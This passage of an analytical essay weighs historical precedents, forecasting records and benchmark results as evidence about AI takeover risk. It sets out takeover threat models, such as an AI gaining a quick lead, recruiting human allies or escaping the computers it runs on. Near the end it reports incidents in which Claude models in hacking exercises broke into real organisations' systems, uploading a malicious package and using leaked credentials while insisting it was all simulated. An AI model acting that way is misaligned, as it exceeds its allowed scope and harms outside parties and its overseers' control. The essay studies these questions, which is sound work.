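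He concludes that past cases give little support to claims that the risk of extinction is negligible or that it is above 50%. Only the megafauna comparison produces a figure that high. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that none of these classes is close enough to AI for the figures to mean much, but he already concedes much of this by giving wide ranges.

### When the count is zero

Earlier inventions are the class closest to the argument from failed alarms. People invented several things that might have seemed capable of killing everyone, and none did. To estimate a rate from that record, Freitas-Groff needed a prior, a description of what he thought the rate might be before looking at any cases.

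He used a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate *p* that lies between 0 and 1. It has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary past cases, *a* extinctions and *b* survivals. The weight it gives to each possible rate is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

If the rate is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the two expressions simply adds *n* to *b*, so the result is another Beta distribution, with an average of

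*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff set both *a* and *b* to 0.5, which gives an expected rate of

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

He then had to decide how many inventions had threatened extinction. He listed those for which he could imagine a story ending in disaster. Grouping them into distinct categories gave a fifty-year estimate of 5 per cent, which means *n* was 9. Counting inventions separately gave 0.6 per cent, for an *n* of about 81. A third method, which started from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks, gave 6.3 per cent, for an *n* of about 7.

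The prior matters just as much. The table compares his prior with a uniform one, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (*a* = *b* = 1), and a sceptical one, which averages 1 per cent (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 9.9).

| Inventions survived | Uniform prior | Freitas-Groff's prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 11.1% | 6.3% | 0.59% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 0.53% |
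| 81 | 1.2% | 0.61% | 0.11% |

Once we count any inventions, the estimates range from 11.1 per cent down to 0.11 per cent, although everyone agrees that the number of extinctions is zero. With no extinctions to count, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, while the denominator depends on how finely someone divides the history of technology. Listing gunpowder, dynamite and TNT separately instead of under "explosives" would lower the estimate without adding any information about AI.

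Even without a prior, the record makes some rates implausible. If each invention had a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would survive nine of them only about 1 per cent of the time (0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01). Nine harmless inventions are therefore good evidence against a rate above 40 per cent, and 81 are equally good evidence against a rate above 5.5 per cent. This still assumes that observer selection doesn't bias the record and that the inventions were alike enough to share one rate.

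Freitas-Groff thinks his estimate is probably too high, because he started from an even chance of extinction and ignored how long humanity has already survived. Someone who thinks AI is unlike all earlier inventions should set *n* to zero, which leaves her with the prior she started with.

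## Artificial intelligence's own record of missed promises and beaten forecasts

Someone who thinks AI is too unlike other inventions to compare with them can still look at how forecasts about AI have turned out since the 1950s. Doubters quote the founders of the field, several of whom expected machines as intelligent as people by about 1980. Believers quote the people who thought a computer would need decades more to beat the best Go players. AI belongs with fusion power as an unkept promise if the founders' forecasts are typical, or with the aeroplane as an invention wrongly dismissed if the Go forecasts are.

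### What the founders said

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Its organisers wanted to make machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they hoped to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems that summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses this prediction and four others.

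In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline. AI systems now also discover and prove important new theorems.

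Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the sources of many early AI predictions, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the prediction, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defence, because people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind even if machines were better at everything. Simon's caveat covered only who would be doing the work in 1980, so his prediction about what machines would be able to do was unhedged, and it was wrong.

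The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop that stories of fast takeover still depend on. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" and leave people with no need to work. He guessed that this would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 and put the cost at roughly $500 million. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before 2000. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had named in 1962.

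The most extravagant prediction of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, that it would reach genius level within months, and that its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot in his article and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

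Minsky had an obvious reason to deny the remark, but Darrach's other errors make Minsky more believable. Doubters don't need the quotation anyway, because Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

### How widespread the optimism was

The predictions of a few famous optimists don't show what the whole field expected. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it. The earliest survey he knows of dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. By 2022 the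 first two groups, well over half of the respondents, had been proved wrong, but the third group's forecast has held up.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. Newcomb and Rutherford had been careless in the same way when they rejected one approach in words that applied to every approach.

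Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different sort of machine, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. This fairly describes the neural networks that now do both. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent, and in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

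Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but he thinks its promoters were mostly promising profitable expert systems for narrow tasks. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against overselling. The founders were badly wrong, but doubters overstate their case when they describe AI as a promise that every generation has made and broken, because many later researchers had learned from the founders' mistake.

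### Always about twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. In 34 of them, the date was 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had clustered at about the same distance. A forecaster who says "twenty years" makes the work sound important and is unlikely to face embarrassment before retiring. The study found much less support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

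Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how each prediction was justified for one recording who was an expert. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were among those in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

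Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions said that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. Perhaps the first group knew more, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

The clustering is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "twenty years" without an argument. It doesn't show that the forecasts were too early, because most of the 95 predicted dates had not yet passed. A typical forecast made in 2012 was for human-level AI between 2028 and 2037.

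Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only a lot of work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. They thought nobody could sensibly say when a proof would come, and AI helped to produce one in November 2026. They also note that experts forecast best when they soon find out whether they were right. People predicting when a computer will win a particular game get this feedback, but people predicting human-level AI don't.

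### The game of Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last longer. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second and scored each with a formula tuned by its programmers. This approach failed at Go because there were too many positions to search and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead.

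Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times published an article on the difficulty of Go. It quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game but was not an AI researcher. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he said, adding that it might take even longer. People often attribute this forecast to the newspaper, which made none of its own.

By 2014 Go programs were much stronger. They now judged a position by playing it out to the end many times, with partly random moves, and counting the wins. That March the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that a program might beat a top professional on equal terms in "maybe ten years", but said he did not like making predictions.

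AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, did it in two years. Its designers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time. They improved this network by having it play against versions of itself, then trained a second network to estimate who would win from any position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising moves and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions, so it could search far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

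In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, studied those games and expected to beat the program 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

Hut's forecast was off by about eighty years and Coulom's by about eight, while Lee was wrong about a match a few weeks away. Hut was thinking of the programs of 1997, which he said a reasonably intelligent person could beat after a few months' practice. Coulom knew how quickly programs had improved, but he did not know that neural networks were about to improve them again. Evidence of this was public by December 2014, when a group that included some of AlphaGo's designers published a network that could predict 55 per cent of expert moves. Lee judged AlphaGo by games it had played five months earlier, and DeepMind had been improving it since.

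Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. One did in less than nine, although Hsu had expected it to rely on fast search rather than learning. His forecast is much less famous than Hut's because people who collect wrong dismissals can't use it as an example.

The Go case is good evidence that a machine can pass the best humans sooner than informed people expect, but much weaker evidence about what a machine could do in the world. Go has complete rules, a board both players can see in full, and a clear winner. A program can also practise as often as its owners can afford. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Believers in a fast takeover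 expect this sort of sudden rise, but AlphaGo Zero's required no physical experiments. An AI trying to defeat a government couldn't rehearse millions of times against the real one, and its opponents wouldn't be limited to a fixed set of moves.

A program that plays better than any human can also be unreliable. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program, KataGo, in 14 games out of 15. He slowly encircled a large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and the program did not respond to the threat. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a hidden weakness in a superhuman system, but Pelrine learned the method from researchers who had trained another program to find it. People facing a hostile AI might not get thousands of practice games in which to find such a weakness.

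According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the founders of AI believed that anyone who understood how great chess is played would have reached the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue could play only chess and AlphaGo only Go, though companies now also use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which AlphaGo improved, to train language models.

### A tournament about extinction

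In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Some were experts on these dangers and others were "superforecasters", who had done very well in earlier contests to predict events a year or two ahead. Between June and October they made forecasts alone and in groups, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for success. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

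The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about extinction caused by AI, which the experts put at 3 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent. A takeover that left people alive would not count as extinction, so neither figure measures the chance of takeover. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader cites a separate group of 13 forecasters, Samotsvety, who put the chance of takeover by a misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. Their figure assumes that no catastrophe occurs before the arrival of advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically.

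The experts were not a representative sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. The format of the answers may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The organisers' staff expected a smaller effect on practised forecasters but had not measured it.

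The superforecasters' other answers varied greatly with the exact question, and they were much more willing to predict capable AI than a transformed society. They gave a 50 per cent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. But they gave only a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and a 3.75 per cent chance that by then it would have made the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year.

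By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results of four AI tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to each result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
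| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. As with Fermi's ten per cent, one unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. But if the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. The results were not independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, but both groups still clearly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

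Superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the tournament's questions, the average individual forecaster did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events. That rule did poorly on the AI questions, however.

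The superforecasters' mistake about AI's abilities does not mean that their 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk is also too low, because people who did better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The mistake could still matter indirectly, since the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If they kept the risk at 1.5 per cent with such an arrival and 0.2 per cent without it, raising the chance of arrival from 13 per cent to 60 per cent would raise the total risk from about 0.4 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is still a third of the experts' estimate, so most of the disagreement must be about what such an AI would do.

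### Tests and work in 2026

Since the Olympiad result, AI has passed much harder tests in mathematics. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI worked with more than sixty mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of original problems with unpublished answers. The leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent. In July 2025 Epoch added a hardest tier of fifty problems, each based on a few weeks of research by a professor or postdoctoral researcher. The best score was about 5 per cent, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

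Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected twelve faulty problems and removed seven others in June 2026. Even if Astra had failed all seven, it would have scored about 84 per cent on the original fifty. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

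QbitAI adds that Astra had solved only 2 of 68 open problems in a newer set that requires complete, computer-checkable proofs. That result was a poor guide to how long harder problems would remain unsolved, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later.

Paid work has been harder for AI than tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes having models attempt tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The aim was to learn why AI's test scores have risen faster than its effect on the economy. Test designers usually choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. In real work, a model also has to find out what the job requires and use a variety of tools.

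*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task in a second round of testing in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

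This is good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how much of a job a model can do, but it doesn't show that progress on real work is slow. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test that uses real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and counts those that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best system met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects at launch and 15.8 per cent in 2026. Both tests also set a high bar, because an employer needs the whole job done properly. An AI that failed at graphic design could still be dangerous if it were good enough at persuasion or hacking.

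Experts now expect general AI within a few decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. When the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen is included, the date by which the experts thought it more likely than not was closer to the late 2050s.

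The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2047, whereas their counterparts in 2022 gave 13 per cent by 2070. The earlier question was not limited to non-physical work, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, because the difference is so large.

The panel may still be updating its forecasts too slowly. In April and May, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

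### Which way the errors ran

In the table, "too early" means that forecasters expected something sooner than it came, and "too late" means that they expected it later. The periods refer to when people made the forecasts.

| Period | Games and benchmarks | General ability | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | Too early (chess) | Too early | Too early (an end to human work) |
| 1974–2015 | Too late (Go) | Mostly not yet due | Too early (expert systems) |
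| 2016–2021 | Mixed | Mostly not yet due | Too early (driverless cars) |
| 2022–2026 | Too late | Not yet due | Mostly not yet due |

AI progress on benchmarks began to beat forecasts fairly recently. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that language models then improved so quickly in 2022 and 2023 that most experts were surprised. Someone who doubted predictions of fast progress because the field's founders had been too optimistic would have been about right in 2021 but badly wrong by 2023.

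The accuracy of AI forecasts has varied by the kind of task as well as by period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' 2016 predictions with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, and none had done so when Asterisk compiled its list. So far, progress has come earlier than predicted in language and code but later in physical work. This is a problem for takeover scenarios in which an AI quickly builds its own factories, though less of a problem for those in which it persuades people to build them.

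The journalist Dylan Matthews once thought that people who devoted their careers to AI in the mid-2010s were making a bad bet. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that the bet succeeded far beyond what he had imagined. But they were betting that AI would matter a great deal, and Matthews says his mistake was not a failure to share their exact view of its dangers. Their being right about AI's importance is some reason to listen to them about takeover, but nobody has a track record on takeover itself.

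Forecasts about society remain much more cautious than the test results might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company employees and others to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the experts expected economic growth to rise to about 4 per cent a year by 2050, which would double an economy in 18 years. They could be underestimating AI, as the 2022 forecasters did, or overestimating it, as the field's founders did. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament, including some on employment and the size of the software industry, comes due in 2030.

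## What a precedent must share with AI takeover

AI systems have beaten most recent forecasts of their test scores, but a machine can win at Go or prove a famous theorem without anyone losing control of anything. A fast takeover requires five things:

1. Machines far abler than people are possible.
2. They come soon.
3. One system, or one group of systems, quickly gains a large lead.
4. Its aims conflict with ours.
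5. People resist and fail.

A slower takeover could happen without a quick lead, because several systems might gain control over decades.

Suppose someone gives these five claims chances of 90, 80, 50, 50 and 50 per cent, in each case assuming that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives a 9 per cent chance of a fast takeover. If flight and Go convinced her that far more capable machines were certain to come soon, her estimate would rise only to 12.5 per cent. If she instead decided that conflicting aims and failed resistance each had only a 10 per cent chance, it would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

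The table shows which of the claims each precedent bears on, whichever side it helps.

| Precedent | Possible | Soon | Quick lead | Conflicting aims | Failed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear fission | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Computer Go | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Only on the board |
| Fusion power | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
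| Leaded petrol | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans and other animals | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The conquistadors | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The cases both sides cite most often are about invention. Aeroplanes and reactors have no aims, so we can't learn from them whether a machine's aims would conflict with ours. Fission is relevant to what happens after someone gains a lead, because only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. It did not conquer the world, but people made that choice. Hanson's growth transitions are relevant to speed, but he expected the whole economy to accelerate, which would not put one system ahead of the rest.

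### Why fission was quick and fusion slow

Anyone who uses nuclear history to judge when AI will arrive has to choose between fission and fusion as the precedent, though both rest on the same physics. The Chicago reactor first ran four years after the discovery of fission. Physicists in Rutherford's laboratory fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, and 92 years later no fusion plant supplies electricity.

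Fission was easier than fusion partly because nuclei don't repel neutrons, so Fermi's uranium could react at room temperature. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so a fusion reactor like ITER has to hold its fuel at more than a hundred million degrees.

Fermi's team could also tell in advance that a reactor would work. They built small test piles to measure *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron would produce in a pile too large for any to escape. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. An early pile in 1941 gave 0.87. Purer materials raised the figure to just over 1 in the summer of 1942, and the team then knew that a big enough pile would run. Fusion researchers had no comparably dependable number, and their hot fuel kept leaking out of its magnetic fields in ways they had not foreseen.

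AI progress looks more like fission than fusion in this respect. Developers can use small training runs to estimate how accurately a larger model will predict text, though they can't estimate everything it will be able to do. They also have far more money than fusion researchers ever had.

Self-improvement may have its own version of *k*. Suppose AI's help with research turns each advance that people make into *k* further advances, and each of those into *k* more. As long as *k* is below 1, the total is

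1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

A *k* of 0.5 doubles progress and a *k* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, progress keeps accelerating until something else runs short. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If AI's help explained the whole doubling and had made no difference before, *k* would be about 0.5. That is well below 1, but Fermi's *k* rose past 1 in about a year. Outsiders can't check where AI's *k* is heading because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

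The philosopher David Thorstad expects progress to run into limits instead. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes his argument that research is becoming less productive, that chips are getting harder to shrink, and that any route to better AI will eventually be limited by shortages and the laws of physics. Progress must hit limits at some point, but his argument doesn't establish whether that happens before or after machines can overpower people.

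Fusion also gives doubters less support than they suppose. American physicists set off a fusion explosion in 1952, using a fission bomb to ignite it. Controlling the reaction has taken decades, and a takeover is a failure of control. Fusion is therefore better evidence against a promise of powerful AI that stays under control than against powerful AI itself. The comparison is limited, however, because the physicists meant their device to explode, while a takeover would happen against the wishes of the AI's makers.

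### Magic and missing mechanisms

Brooks's complaint about magical thinking applies to all five claims, but more strongly to some than to others. He argues that nobody knows the limits of a technology far beyond our own, so nobody can refute what enthusiasts say about it. He imagines showing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would not guess that it needed recharging, and might suppose that it could turn lead into gold. But not knowing how something works can also make us expect too little of it. Newton would probably not guess that he could use the phone to talk to people on the other side of the world.

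Believers in AI takeover reply that Rutherford, too, lacked only a mechanism when he dismissed atomic power. But Szilard's chain reaction was testable, because he could say that it required an element that gave off enough neutrons to sustain it. If no such element had existed, he would have been wrong.

A believer can answer Brooks in the same way about whether far more capable machines are possible. Human brains show that matter can think, and they run on about 20 watts, so a sceptic would have to explain why nothing could do better. Brooks accepts that human-level AI is possible in principle.

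His charge is much stronger against the claim that a superintelligence would overcome any resistance. Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. A perfect player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses, and nobody can forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year. A believer who says the machine "would find a way" has not explained why overcoming human resistance is different. To make the claim testable, she could say how much computing power the machine would need, how long it would have to go unnoticed and what help it would need from people. Rutherford's mistake doesn't excuse her from this, because it was about a source of energy, not a contest with an opponent.

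### Animals, companies and the makers of a rival

The most familiar precedent for losing control to something cleverer is what humans did to other animals, which Russell calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Clearing forests for crops was enough to cause this, without any hatred of gorillas.

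Human dominance over other species is stronger evidence about control than about extinction. Freitas-Groff's figures for extinction depend on whether one compares AI with humans or with an average ape, and many animals have become more numerous because of us, including sheep, which number more than a billion. But no other species decides what happens to it when people want something else. This has happened only once, though, so we can't use it to estimate a rate.

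Humans' rise to dominance over other animals does not support a fast AI takeover. People with brains about as large as ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed, and our dominance grew as they passed on tools and knowledge over many generations. Believers in a fast takeover can answer that AI systems can copy in seconds what they have learned. That is a good reason to expect AI to be faster, but it comes from how computers work, not from the history of humans and other animals.

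A more serious objection is that gorillas did not design us, so they could not choose our goals, test us or switch us off. Companies are closer to AI here, because people create them and write the laws they operate under. Leggett, cited by Bareis and colleagues, likens uncontrolled AI to a market economy whose single goal is a return on capital. The makers of leaded petrol fit this description. They did not want to poison anyone, but they kept selling a fuel that did. Governments took decades to ban it, but the ban shows that people can defeat a powerful organisation whose aims conflict with theirs. It helped that a company needs staff, customers and courts, and can't easily disobey all of them.

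### The conquistadors

Small groups have taken over large states before. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three that did so within about thirty years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

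In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he was responding to a simplistic model in which nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. The three conquests are good counterexamples to the regional version of that rule. They are also a partial answer to Brooks, because they require no magic. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but their enemies could still kill them, and Kokotajlo thinks better strategy and diplomacy gave them the rest of the advantage they needed. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. An AI might likewise gain power by advising one group of people in a struggle against another.

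Critics, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was a major reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from both a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war.

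Kokotajlo also denies that he picked convenient cases. He says that all three men came from one small region at one time, and that he found Afonso only after predicting that a third example must exist. That is a better test than most lists of precedents have passed, but he was still looking for a success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. A full count of such expeditions would show how often boldness and better weapons were enough.

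The conquistadors' forces were also larger than they look. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign of diplomatic skill, but he infers the skill largely from the victories. The Aztecs' unpopularity may have mattered more. The Spanish later betrayed their allies. An AI would likewise need to find people who had reasons to help it and didn't foresee what would happen to them.

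These conquests were also not fast in the sense used in the AI debate. Cortés needed more than two years, and Spain did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. An ocean separated the conquistadors' home from their enemies, whereas an AI would start on computers that its opponents own and power, and it would have to escape or protect those computers. Cortés also clearly wanted an empire, while the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether an AI would want one.

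### What the academic literature leaves out

Academic research has paid little attention to such practical conditions. Bareis and colleagues searched two large journal databases in September 2024 and found 233 papers on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, then analysed the remaining 81. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. Many gave probabilities or dates, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI partly by consciousness or self-awareness.

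The missing conditions are a serious gap, because whether resistance failed would depend partly on who owns the computers and who can turn them off. Consciousness matters less. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol whether or not it was conscious, and Leonard Dung, a philosopher in the sample, describes the threat in terms of abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers must put first. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a claim can be true even if most papers about it are weak, and they don't report how many of the 81 papers had each fault. They acknowledge that the databases they searched miss some of the field's views. The databases also miss most evidence about how the newest systems behave, since companies and independent testers usually publish it themselves, and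 much of it appeared after the search.

### Looking at the machines themselves

We would rely less on comparisons with gorillas and conquistadors if we could study the systems that might take over, and by 2026 researchers could do this to some extent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

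In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Making the outside world look more real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

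This is direct but limited evidence about conflicting aims. Anthropic blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no goal beyond the exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. The damage was a by-product of the task, so the behaviour is more like selling leaded petrol than like Cortés's pursuit of an empire. But pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, which weakens the argument that people, unlike gorillas, can choose and check what their rivals will want.

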